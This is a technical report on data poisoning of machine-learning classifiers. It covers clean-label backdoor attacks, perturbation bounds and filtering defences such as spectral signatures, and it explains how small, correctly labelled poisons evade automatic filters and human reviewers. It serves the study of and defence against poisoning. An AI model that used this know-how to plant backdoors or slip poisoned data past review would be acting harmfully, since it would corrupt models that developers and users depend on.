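# Why bounded clean-label data poisoning is harder to filter out than unbounded poisoning

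## Clean labels, perturbation bounds and the claim about filtering

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. In unbounded poisoning, the attacker may insert any input with any label. In bounded clean-label poisoning, the attacker may only alter examples slightly, and each label must remain one that a person would call correct. A common argument in the field holds that unbounded poisoning is easier to stop because arbitrary examples look odd, so a defender can remove them by checking the dataset once. Slightly altered, correctly labelled examples are said to pass that check and still do their damage.

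Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which developers build by supervised training. The developer collects examples, each an input $x$ (say, a photograph) with a label $y$ ("dog"), and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make its outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. A loss function, usually cross-entropy for classifiers, measures the disagreement. Cross-entropy grows as the model assigns less probability to the given label. Training does not check whether a label is true or where a photograph came from. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry explain in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* that large datasets are expensive to build and curate, so developers take examples from untrusted sources and count on a few bad ones doing little harm. This is reasonable when the errors are accidental but fails when somebody has designed them.

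### What the attacker controls and wants

The attacker in this literature alters the training data but not the training code. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider malicious users of a system that trains on user submissions, and a defender who removes outliers before training on the rest. Jia, Cao and Gong also let the attacker modify or delete existing examples. In this report, a poison is any example that the attacker has changed or added.

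Attackers usually poison only a small part of the training set. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, allow 500 poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Papers tend to report such budgets as percentages, but *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark study of published attacks, warns against comparing attacks that way, because at a fixed percentage an attack's success can still depend strongly on dataset size. Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim's model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and may know its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows neither.

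Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Turner and colleagues consider this fairly easy to notice, because the developer can measure accuracy on a holdout set of examples kept out of training. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one test input, which the attacker must choose in advance. The rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged, so its holdout accuracy looks normal. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' 2017 version, the attacker adds the trigger to a small number of random training images and changes their labels to the class that the model should later output. Anyone who can add the trigger to an input can then control the model's answer, and measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal the attack.

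Bounded clean-label poisoning is compatible with all of these aims. Most of the attacks relevant to the filtering argument are targeted or backdoor attacks, but *ECLIPSE* (2024) proposes a defence against indiscriminate attacks that add imperceptible changes to correctly labelled images. With a holdout test, a developer could detect that something had gone wrong in such a case, but could not identify which images to remove, as a filter must.

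### The attacker's problem as a two-level optimisation

Suppose the attacker wants a test image $x_t$ to come out as class $y_{adv}$. The attacker takes $k$ correctly labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$, adds a change $\delta_i$ to each, and keeps the labels. Call the resulting poisons $D_p$ and the clean training data $D_{tr}$. Up to notation, Hong and colleagues give the attacker's task as

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k} \mathcal{L}_{adv}(x_t, y_{adv}; f_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{tr}(D_{tr} \cup D_p; \theta),$$

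$$\text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The second expression in the first line describes ordinary training. The developer, unaware of the attack, finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit all the data, including the poisons. The expression before it describes the attacker's choice of changes, which aims to give the trained model a low adversarial loss, meaning that the model confidently misclassifies $x_t$. The last line is the perturbation bound, which caps the size of the change to each image at $\epsilon$. The attacker accepts this bound only to stay inconspicuous.

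Finding the best changes is a nested optimisation problem that attackers cannot solve exactly for large networks, because they would have to train a whole model to test each candidate set of changes. They use shortcuts instead. If the developer fine-tunes a pretrained network, the attacker can alter the poisons until their internal activations in that network are close to those of the target image. After fine-tuning on the poisons and their labels, the model tends to give the target the same label as the poisons. Models trained from scratch are harder to attack, because the attacker cannot know their activations beforehand. The best-known method for attacking them is gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew* (2020). A gradient gives the direction in which training moves the parameters, and the attacker shapes the poisons so that their gradient aligns with the one that would make the model misclassify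 the target.

The unbounded problem drops the last line and the restriction on labels, so the attacker can pick each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ from everything the dataset format permits. These options include every bounded clean-label poison. Without a filter, the best unbounded attack is therefore at least as strong as the best bounded one, and an attacker's only reason to accept the bound is that someone may inspect the data.

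### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of $3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3072$ numbers, one for each of the three colour channels at each pixel. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A change $\delta$ is a list of 3072 differences, and two norms are in common use for its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

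The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which combines the changes over the whole image.

Poisoning attacks mostly use ℓ∞ bounds, while the guarantee that Hong and colleagues prove for their defence is in ℓ2, so they need to convert one into the other. They take the worst case, in which the attacker shifts all 3072 values by the full allowance:

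$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 1.74, \qquad \sqrt{3072 \times (16/255)^2} \approx 3.48.$$

Any change within 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, and any change within 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 3.48. However, a change within one of these ℓ2 bounds can exceed the corresponding ℓ∞ bound. For example, turning four pixels from black to white changes twelve values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$. This is within the ℓ2 bound of 3.48, but each value changes by about sixteen times the ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, and the change could easily be noticeable on a small image.

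Nominally equal perturbation bounds also need not allow equally strong attacks. Hong and colleagues found that attacks bounded by 3.48 in ℓ2 often had lower success rates than attacks bounded by 16/255 in ℓ∞, and they raised the ℓ2 bound to 6.43 for some experiments. Papers may also report bounds on different pixel scales. Turner and colleagues test ℓ2 bounds of 300, 600 and 1200 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which are equivalent to about 1.2, 2.4 and 4.7 for values from 0 to 1.

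Here, "bounded" means that there is a limit on how much each example can change, which the filtering argument requires. Other work bounds different quantities. Jia and colleagues prove that their defence keeps a prediction fixed as long as the number of modified, deleted or inserted examples stays below a threshold, but they don't limit how much any one example may change. Hong and colleagues' guarantee limits the sum of the changes over all the images in the dataset. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* distinguishes bounded from unbounded manipulation of inputs and labels, and offers guarantees for both kinds of manipulation.

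### Two properties that come apart

"Bounded clean-label" joins a statement about the label to a statement about the size of the change. Either can hold without the other.

| | Small change to the input | Large change to the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean label** | A photograph of a dog with faint computed noise, at most 16/255 per colour value, labelled "dog" (the kind of poison in *Witches' Brew*) | A photograph of an aeroplane under noise that anyone can see, still labelled "aeroplane" |
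| **Dirty label** | An untouched photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | A photograph of a frog with a bright cross stamped in one corner, labelled "aeroplane" (the backdoor of Gu and colleagues) |

The bottom-left cell holds the label-flipping attack. The attack's perturbation $\delta$ is zero under every norm, so no limit on the size of $\delta$ could exclude it, but a person who looks at the picture immediately sees that the label is wrong. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) provides a defence against this attack.

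The top-right cell contains many attacks that their inventors call clean-label. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists "true clean-label attacks" among the open problems, because existing methods often permit changes so large that the poisons are visibly corrupted. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* also disputes whether some attacks described as clean-label deserve the name. Part of the disagreement is over how large a "small" perturbation can be. Hong and colleagues used 16/255 for their main experiments because attacks at 8/255 did not succeed often enough in their set-up to make a serious test, and they describe the perturbations in such attacks as invisible to humans.

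The bottom-right cell depends on the norm. A cross of a few pixels that turns dark pixels white is a large change in ℓ∞ but a moderate one in ℓ2.

Clean labels and perturbation bounds are linked, because a small enough change to a correctly labeled image leaves the label correct, as long as the attacker doesn't edit it. A tight bound therefore in effect guarantees a clean label without anyone having to look at the image. Leaving the label alone is not enough. One method of Turner and colleagues uses a generative network to blend an image of one class gradually into an image of another, such as a frog into a horse. "Frog" is a fair description early in the sequence, but by the end the image shows a horse and the unedited label is wrong. They therefore had to choose a degree of blending that made the image harder to learn from while keeping the label plausible. Their other method adds computed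 noise under a norm bound and involved the same tradeoff, since more noise made the attack stronger but the labels less believable.

### The claim, premise by premise

A filter scores each training example by how suspicious it looks, then removes the most suspicious ones or passes them to a person. Its feasible set is the set of input-label pairs it would let through.

1. Unbounded poisons stand out: their scores differ clearly from those of clean examples, and they fall outside the feasible set.
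2. A defender who scores every example once will therefore find them.
3. Bounded clean-label poisons do not stand out, to the filter or to a human reviewer.
4. They change the trained model in the way the attacker wants all the same.

The conclusion is that filtering deals with unbounded poisoning and fails against the bounded clean-label kind.

Turner and colleagues are the clearest source for the first half. They write that the backdoor attack of Gu and colleagues relies on inputs that are often clearly mislabelled and "can thus be detected even by fairly rudimentary data filtering", and they support this with a small filtering experiment. This evidence is narrower than premise 1 because these poisons are detectable by their false labels. An attack that used strange inputs with defensible labels would need a separate test.

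The most direct support for premise 3 is in *Witches' Brew*, where an outlier detector was "only marginally more successful than random guessing" at finding the poisons. *ECLIPSE* attributes the difficulty of detecting such attacks to the combination of the norm bound and clean labels. Another defence paper, *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), lists four reasons that targeted attacks are hard to detect: the perturbation is constrained, the label is unchanged, there is no trigger, and the model's general performance does not suffer.

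Turner and colleagues do not assert premise 3 in full. They "accept the possibility that the poisoned samples might be flagged as outliers", reasoning that nobody can promise to evade every inspection method. They hope instead that the samples will get past a human reviewer. Ordinary datasets contain plenty of poor pictures, so a person who sees a murky aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" has little reason to suspect an attack. Premise 3 therefore contains two claims, one about automatic scores and one about human judgement, and a poisoned sample could be flagged by the scores but still accepted by the reviewer.

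Hong and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, in a passage that describes the field as a cat-and-mouse game. They begin with the attackers' view that clean-label poisons "remain effective by evading" filters based on statistical signatures, even when the victim curates the data carefully. They favour the reply that small perturbations are fragile and that a diffusion model can remove them from the images before training. They do not claim in the 2024 version that one pass is enough to catch unbounded poisons; they describe only their own denoising step as running once. In June 2025 they issued a revision titled *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. Its abstract specifies that the guarantee holds under the ℓ2 norm, where the earlier one referred to p-norm bounded perturbations in general, and it does not compare bounded with unbounded poisons.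 Since this paper does not argue for Premise 2, the premise has to rest on experiments with filters.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it, because poison that gets past a filter is no threat if it has no effect on the model. When Turner and colleagues restricted Gu and colleagues' attack to correctly labelled images, it almost stopped working. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten. The model can learn "aeroplane" from a picture that plainly shows one, so the trigger adds nothing. The model came to depend on the trigger only when Turner and colleagues also made the images harder to classify.

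Later attacks succeed much more often. Hong and colleagues ran each attack on CIFAR-10 against 100 different targets, with changes of at most 16/255 and no defence in place. With white-box knowledge, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time against fine-tuned models, and Witches' Brew succeeded in 65% of attempts against models trained from scratch.

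## How filtering catches unbounded poisons in one pass

The defence behind premises 1 and 2 is older than the clean-label attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls it data sanitization. It assumes that a poison resembling the clean data should have little effect on the trained model, so an attacker who wants a large effect must insert data that looks different. Bounded clean-label attacks are a counterexample, but Koh et al. found that the assumption held up well for unbounded poisons in their experiments, where the filters defeated every existing poisoning attack tested. They then designed coordinated poisons that got past the same filters, so the earlier result covers only attackers who don't account for the filter.

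Most of these experiments concern indiscriminate attacks on linear text classifiers. Each example in the Enron spam dataset is an email, represented by 5,116 word counts and labeled "spam" or "not spam". The attacker adds 3% more examples and may choose their word counts and labels freely. This poisoning is unbounded because a poison doesn't have to resemble any original email.

### The filtering procedure

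The defender works through five steps.

1. Fit a detector to the whole dataset $D$, poisons included. This gives a set of parameters $\beta$, such as the average input of each class.
2. Give every example a score $s_\beta(x,y)$, which is higher for more unusual examples.
3. Choose a threshold $\tau_y$ for each class $y$, so that a fixed share of the class scores above it.
4. Drop every example that reaches its class's threshold. The survivors are the examples in the feasible set, $F_\beta = \{(x,y) : s_\beta(x,y) < \tau_y\}$.
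5. Train the model on the survivors.

In step 1 the defender fits the detector to contaminated data because no other data is available. This does limited harm when there are few poisons. Suppose 3% of a class's examples are poisons, all at the same point, a distance $r$ from the average of the clean examples. They shift the class average by only $0.03r$ and still lie $0.97r$ from the shifted average.

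The threshold in step 3 works as a quota. Koh and colleagues set it to remove 5% of each class, whether or not anyone has attacked. Enron has 4,137 clean training emails, so a 3% attack adds about 124 poisons, and 5% of the combined set is about 213 emails. Even a perfect filter would delete about 89 genuine emails along with the poisons. A quota can also be too small. If an attacker added 120 poisons to a class of 2,000 clean examples, the filter would remove 106 examples from that class, and at least 14 poisons would survive however well the filter ranked them.

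A single threshold for the whole dataset would avoid this second problem, but scores from different classes are often not comparable. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports this difficulty with SPECTRE, a filter that fits a separate statistical model to each class. The test used CIFAR-10 with 1,500 mislabelled images, all but one of which carried the same false label. When SPECTRE deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall, 2,372 were from the wrong classes, and the filter caught only 23% of the poisons. Deleting the same number from the affected class would have caught about 80%. The defender does not know which class is affected, so in practice they have to delete images from every class.

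### Five ways to score an example

Koh and colleagues compare five scores, each based on a different measure of how unusual a point is. Below, $\mu_y$ is the centroid (average input) of class $y$, and the two classes are labelled $+$ and $-$.

| Filter | What the defender fits | Score of an example $(x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | The class centroids | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$, the distance to the centroid of the example's own class |
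| Slab | The class centroids | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$, which counts only displacement along the line between the two centroids |
| Loss | A model $\theta_D$ trained on all of $D$ | $\ell(\theta_D;x,y)$, the model's loss on the example |
| SVD | $V$, the few directions that account for most of the variation in the inputs | $\lVert(I-VV^\top)x\rVert_2$, the part of the input that those directions leave out |
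| k-NN | Nothing beyond the dataset itself | The distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $D$, with $k=5$ |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard method for finding the directions in $V$. In the experiments, the defender keeps just enough directions to bring the normalised approximation error below 5%.

The L2 and slab scores can disagree. Suppose each email has two features, the spam centroid is $(2,0)$, and the centroid of ordinary mail is $(-2,0)$. Emails A, at $(2,6)$, and B, at $(-2,0)$, are both labelled "spam". B is a typical ordinary email with a false label. The L2 scores are 6 for A and 4 for B, which makes A more suspicious, but the slab scores are 0 for A and 16 for B. The L2 filter catches inputs that are far from their class centroid in any direction, while the slab filter catches inputs that have moved towards or away from the other class, as a mislabelled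 example typically has.

The loss filter catches examples whose labels don't fit what the model has learned from the rest of the data. For a linear model it resembles the slab filter, except that training determines the relevant direction. The SVD filter looks for inputs with an unusual combination of features, such as an email full of words that rarely occur together. The k-NN filter finds isolated examples, even ones that lie between two dense groups and are not far from the centroid.

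As defined here, neither the SVD score nor the k-NN score depends on the label. An untouched photograph of a dog gets the same score whether it is labeled "cat" or "dog", and only the threshold differs. There is therefore no particular reason to expect these two filters to catch a label-flipping attack. The slab filter would miss a bizarre input that lies level with its class centroid along the direction the filter measures. Whether an unbounded poison stands out therefore depends on the poison and the score used.

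Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 attack chooses the poisons with the highest loss among those that the L2 and slab filters let through. When Koh and colleagues ran a somewhat strengthened version of it on Enron, the loss filter caught many of the poisons and brought the test error down to 10.0%. They count this as a defeat for the attack. The error was far below the 23.7% that their own improved version of the attack reached, but still more than three times the 2.9% error of a model trained on clean data.

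Filtering also weakens the poisons it leaves in. The classifiers in these experiments are support vector machines, which train on the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\theta^\top x)$. An example that the model fits badly has the gradient $-yx$, so its pull on the parameters is proportional to the length of $x$. The L2 filter limits this pull by removing examples far from the centroid, so the attacker needs more poisons for the same effect. An attacker who only flips labels can't increase the pull by changing $x$, and in these experiments label flipping did much less damage than the paper's own attacks, which chose inputs as well as labels.

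### An experiment with 1,024 trusted images

The loss filter can fail when the model is a large neural network, because the network can memorise a false label and then have low loss on that example. Turner and colleagues avoided this by scoring the data with a classifier trained only on 1,024 clean images. These stood in for images that came from a trusted source or that somebody had inspected thoroughly.

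They then checked CIFAR-10 with 100 poisons from Gu and colleagues' backdoor attack, in which the trigger was a small black-and-white pattern in one corner. For every image, they computed the probability that the trusted classifier assigned to the given label. Most of the poisons got a probability near zero. They looked through the 300 images with the lowest probabilities and found over 20 of the 100 poisons.

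A random sample of 300 from the 50,000 images would contain, on average,

$$300 \times \frac{100}{50{,}000} = 0.6$$

poisons. The filter raised this more than thirtyfold, and about one in every fifteen images that it put in front of the reviewer was a poison.

A reviewer who finds one poison can use it to find others. A frog labelled "aeroplane" could be an ordinary mistake, but a frog, a truck and a cat all labelled "aeroplane", with the same square in the same corner, are very unlikely to be. The reviewer can then search all 50,000 images for that square without using any statistics. The reviewer also knows that someone has attacked the dataset and which class they were targeting, and can discard everything from the same contributor. This is possible only because the false label and the trigger are visible.

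As an automatic filter, the same method would probably have failed. Nearly 80 of the 100 poisons were not among the 300 images, so deleting those images and training on the rest would have left most of the attack in place. Turner and colleagues also report that 75 poisons are enough to make this attack very effective. The classifier gave almost no probability to the labels of most of the poisons it ranked low, but it must have done the same to the correct labels of many clean images. A classifier trained on about a hundred images per class makes many confident mistakes, so clean images can rank above poisons in the reviewer's list. The method also couldn't detect poisons whose labels were correct. There would have been roughly ten of these, because the attacker picked images at random from ten equally large classes, one of which was the target class.

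The experiment therefore supports a limited form of premise 2. One pass over the data found enough poisons to reveal the attack, but removing the attack required human involvement and a second search.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a filter that removes most poisons automatically and needs no trusted images. During training, the network learns that the trigger alone is enough to predict the target label, so it represents the trigger strongly in its later layers. The poisoned images therefore form a separate group within the target class in those layers, and the filter looks for this group.

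The defender first trains a network on the whole dataset, poisons included. For each class, the defender then records the network's internal activations $R(x_i)$ for every image $x_i$ with that label, subtracts their average $\bar R$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image's score is its squared displacement along that direction:

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

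The defender deletes the highest-scoring images from each class, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons expected. Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Why should the direction of greatest variation point at the poisons? Let $\rho$ be the poisons' share of the class and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the clean and the poisoned images. If the two groups have covariances $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$, the covariance of the mixture is

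$$(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_c+\rho\,\Sigma_p+\rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary variation within each group. The third is extra variation along the line from one group to the other, and it grows with the distance between them. If it is large enough, it determines $v$, and scores along $v$ separate the groups. Tran and colleagues prove that this works when

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\rho},$$

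where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At exactly this distance, the poisons add a variance of $6(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ along the line between the groups, nearly six times the most that ordinary variation could contribute. Under this condition there is a cut-off along $v$ such that less than a share $\rho$ of the clean images lie beyond it and less than a share $\rho$ of the poisons lie within it. They note that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

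The condition becomes harder to meet as poisons become rarer. If they make up 10% of a class, the averages need to be about 7.7σ apart. At 5% the distance is about 11σ, and at 1% about 24σ. An attacker who needs only a handful of poisons therefore has an advantage against this method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the algorithm to models of program code, reports attacks that succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

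The image experiments used higher rates. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean images. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. In one case, they added the trigger to images of aeroplanes and labelled them as birds. Adding these poisons raised the bird class's largest singular value, which measures variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. The poisons thus added variation mainly in one direction, as the theory predicts.

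In the sixteen main runs, the triggered images fooled the original networks between 74% and 99.9% of the time. The filter removed every poison in nine of the runs. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than one percentage point above the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, although the filter also removed many good images.

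The filter missed the most poisons in the runs where the attack had worked least well. The worst case was a bird backdoor with 250 poisons, of which 57 survived. That attack also had the lowest success rate before filtering, at 74.2%. The next worst run left 24 poisons after an attack with 83.3% success. In every run where the attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time, the filter removed all the poisons. This fits the explanation of why the method works, because a network that relies heavily on the trigger also represents it strongly. The failures are also less serious because the surviving poisons belonged to weaker attacks and were too few to matter.

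Tran and colleagues tested the separation condition more directly by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the ordinary variation within it. The filter removed every poison from the merged class. But it failed when they applied it to raw pixels instead of activations, because natural images vary so much that the trigger adds little by comparison. Even with activations, simpler scores such as the length of each activation vector overlapped a lot between poisons and clean images.

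These results strongly support premise 1, but only for one kind of unbounded poison. All the poisons had a false label and shared a trigger, so they formed the compact group that the method needs. Strange inputs without a common feature might not form one. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), a rewritten version of the paper with the 1,024-image experiment, cautions that such methods offer no formal guarantee and may not be robust to attackers who adapt to them.

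### What a single pass requires

All these methods filter in a single pass, in the sense that the defender gives each example one score and acts on it once. But the defender has to build the detector first, which can take most of the effort.

The L2 and slab filters take little computation. The defender reads the data once to compute the centroids and again to measure distances from them. The k-NN filter compares examples with each other, which for 50,000 images means about 1.25 billion pairs if done naively. The loss filter requires a model trained on all the data. Spectral signatures require a fully trained network before the filtering and another after it. Training twice is trivial for CIFAR-10 but would be a serious expense for a model whose training takes up most of the budget.

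Other filters avoid some of this work by using trusted examples, as the 1,024-image experiment did. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much verified clean data published defences assume. Some need 100 examples and several need 1,000, while De-Pois uses 20% of the training set by default, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%. Somebody has to check each trusted example, so the labour grows in proportion to their number. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with enough trusted data would not need the rest of the dataset. They leave open whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting many good examples that differ from it.

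The trusted examples also have to be clean. Han and colleagues cite experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which five representative defences broke down when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poison among 100 trusted images made one of them perform worse than a random baseline. This requirement is manageable for dirty-label poisons, because a person checking a thousand images will notice a frog labelled "aeroplane", but bounded clean-label poisons could slip into the trusted set.

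A third option is to build the detector on a model trained elsewhere. Dey and Islam tried this against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes labels and leaves every image untouched. With 3% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, the trained model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the source class as the attacker's class. False labels can therefore do serious harm without odd inputs, even though they did little damage in the linear text experiments. Dey and Islam scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label, first using features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and then using features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen any of the dataset's labels.

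They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean example, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2. The poisoned network had learned to fit the false labels, so its features made the poisons look as though they belonged to the class the attacker had assigned them. This complicates the advice to "filter the data once", since a single pass can be nearly useless or very good depending on where its features come from. A defender who uses a public encoder needs neither trusted labels nor an extra round of training, but has to trust whoever trained the encoder.

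Ranking the poisons well doesn't guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam retrained the model after each filter, and their best fixed method, which compares each image with the class averages, removed the backdoor completely for one pair of classes. For three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived. Confident Learning, a rival method, ranked the poisons better in two of the four cases, but in the dog-to-cat case it left 2.6 times as much attack success as the class-average method. Dey and Islam also found that, past some point, catching more poisons no longer reduced the attack's success.

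### False positives and the reviewer's time

Poisons are rare, so even an accurate filter flags mostly clean examples. With 250 expected poisons, the spectral signatures algorithm deletes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, so 93% of the deletions are mistakes even when the filter catches every poison. Test accuracy did not suffer in Tran and colleagues' experiments, presumably because losing a few hundred of a class's 5,000 similar photographs matters little.

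Larger cuts remove more good data. In Dey and Islam's reproduction, SPECTRE stopped an attack with 1,500 flipped labels but deleted 20% of every class, or about 10,000 images, at least 8,500 of which had correct labels. The audit based on class averages deleted only about 6%, or some 3,000 images, and gave both a higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. SPECTRE also bases the size of its cut on the number of poisons. A real defender would have to guess that number, and would leave poisons in if the guess were too low or waste data if it were too high.

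A filter can stop an attack by deleting so much data that the model is no longer useful. Han and colleagues compared their filter with others against several backdoor attacks, and only one of the others allowed a significantly lower attack success rate than theirs. That filter discarded so much data that the final model was right less than half the time. Those attacks used clean labels, but a defender could make the same tradeoff against dirty-label attacks.

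Test accuracy can also hide what the filter has removed. Anomaly scores are high for anything rare, including genuine but unusual examples, such as a bird photographed from directly below or an email in a second language. Deleting these hardly changes average accuracy on a test set where they are equally rare. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) remained concerned after the rebuttal that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

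Having a person review flagged examples avoids deleting good data but takes time. In the 1,024-image experiment, a reviewer looked at about fourteen clean images for each poison. That is manageable for 300 images in total, but the work grows quickly with the dataset. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains that it linked to. Those poisons would be twenty times rarer than in the 1,024-image experiment. If an equally good filter for captions again sent the most suspicious 0.6% to reviewers, they would receive 2.4 million images, and only about one in 300 would be a poison. At ten seconds per image, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to review them.

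The defender could check a small part of that pile and stop at the first clear sign of an attack. With one poison in 300, a few thousand images would almost certainly include several. This shortcut depends on the reviewer recognising a poison on sight, and ten seconds is more than enough to notice that a picture's caption describes something else entirely. The 2026 experiments do not show how filters behave at this scale, since Dey and Islam used only CIFAR-10 and Han and colleagues added only Tiny ImageNet, another small benchmark.

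## Why bounded, correctly labelled poisons pass the same filters

A reviewer who checks flagged images against their labels has no obvious reason to reject a bounded clean-label poison, whatever score the filter gave it. Turner and colleagues concede that a filter may flag their images as outliers, but they rely on a reviewer seeing no reason to reject them.

They ran the filter from their 1,024-image experiment on a CIFAR-10 training set containing 300 of their own poisons. The twenty training images with the lowest label probabilities included one poison made with adversarial noise, and its label looked correct. One poison is too few to tell whether the filter works, since twenty random images would include at least one of the 300 about 11% of the time. They also examined the twenty poisons of each kind with the lowest label probabilities. Many of those blended by a generative network were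 badly distorted, but none was clearly mislabelled.

Turner and colleagues were judging their own images, so tests with other reviewers are better evidence. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, asked people to pick out clean images from poisoned datasets. When the attacker had changed labels, people did much better than automated methods but still missed many poisons. When the attacker had changed only the images, people did about as well as random selection and worse than most automated methods. Han and colleagues, citing this study, report that it involved 48 professional annotators and 16 attacks, and that the annotators missed over 86% of the poisons with unchanged labels.

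*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a more direct test. Annotators were asked to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They chose wrongly nearly 80% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, even though they had been warned about backdoors. With 200 groups per dataset, the standard error is just under three percentage points, so the test could have missed a slight ability to spot the poisons.

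A reviewer who has the original image can find every changed pixel by running a program that compares the two files. *Hide and Seek* (2022), which also tests whether people notice altered images, treats such reviewers as the strongest human defenders and suggests that they are most likely to be the owners of the original dataset. But a developer who collects images from the web usually has no originals to compare.

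### How far a small change can move a score

Premise 3 also concerns automatic scores. For the five filters that Koh and colleagues compare, there is a simple limit on how much a bounded change can matter. Suppose that the attacker turns an input $x$ into $x+\delta$ and keeps the label $y$, while the fitted detector stays fixed. For the L2 filter, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x+\delta-\mu_y\|_2 \;\le\; \|x-\mu_y\|_2+\|\delta\|_2.$$

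The same inequality limits how far the score can fall, so it moves by at most $\|\delta\|_2$ in either direction.

The SVD score is the length of a projection of the input. Projecting a vector never lengthens it, so $\delta$ again contributes at most $\|\delta\|_2$. For the k-NN filter, the distance from $x$ to any other example changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. If five examples lay within a distance $r$ of $x$, they lie within $r+\|\delta\|_2$ of the altered input, so the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour grows by at most $\|\delta\|_2$.

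The slab score depends on the product $(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top x$, and the hinge loss of a linear model changes no faster than $\theta^\top x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing $x$ by $\delta$ changes the slab score by at most $\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2\|\delta\|_2$ and the loss by at most $\|\theta\|_2\|\delta\|_2$.

| Score | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|
| L2, SVD, k-NN | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ |
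| Slab | $\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ |
| Hinge or logistic loss of a linear model | $\lVert\theta\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ |

In practice the defender fits the detector to data that includes the poisons, which loosens these limits somewhat. If 500 of a class's 5,000 images each move by at most 1.74, the centroid moves by at most 0.174, and a poison's L2 score changes by at most 1.91. A poison's nearest neighbours may also be poisons that have moved, which doubles the limit for k-NN. The SVD filter has no equally simple limit, because its fitted directions can rotate a lot when two of them account for almost the same amount of variance.

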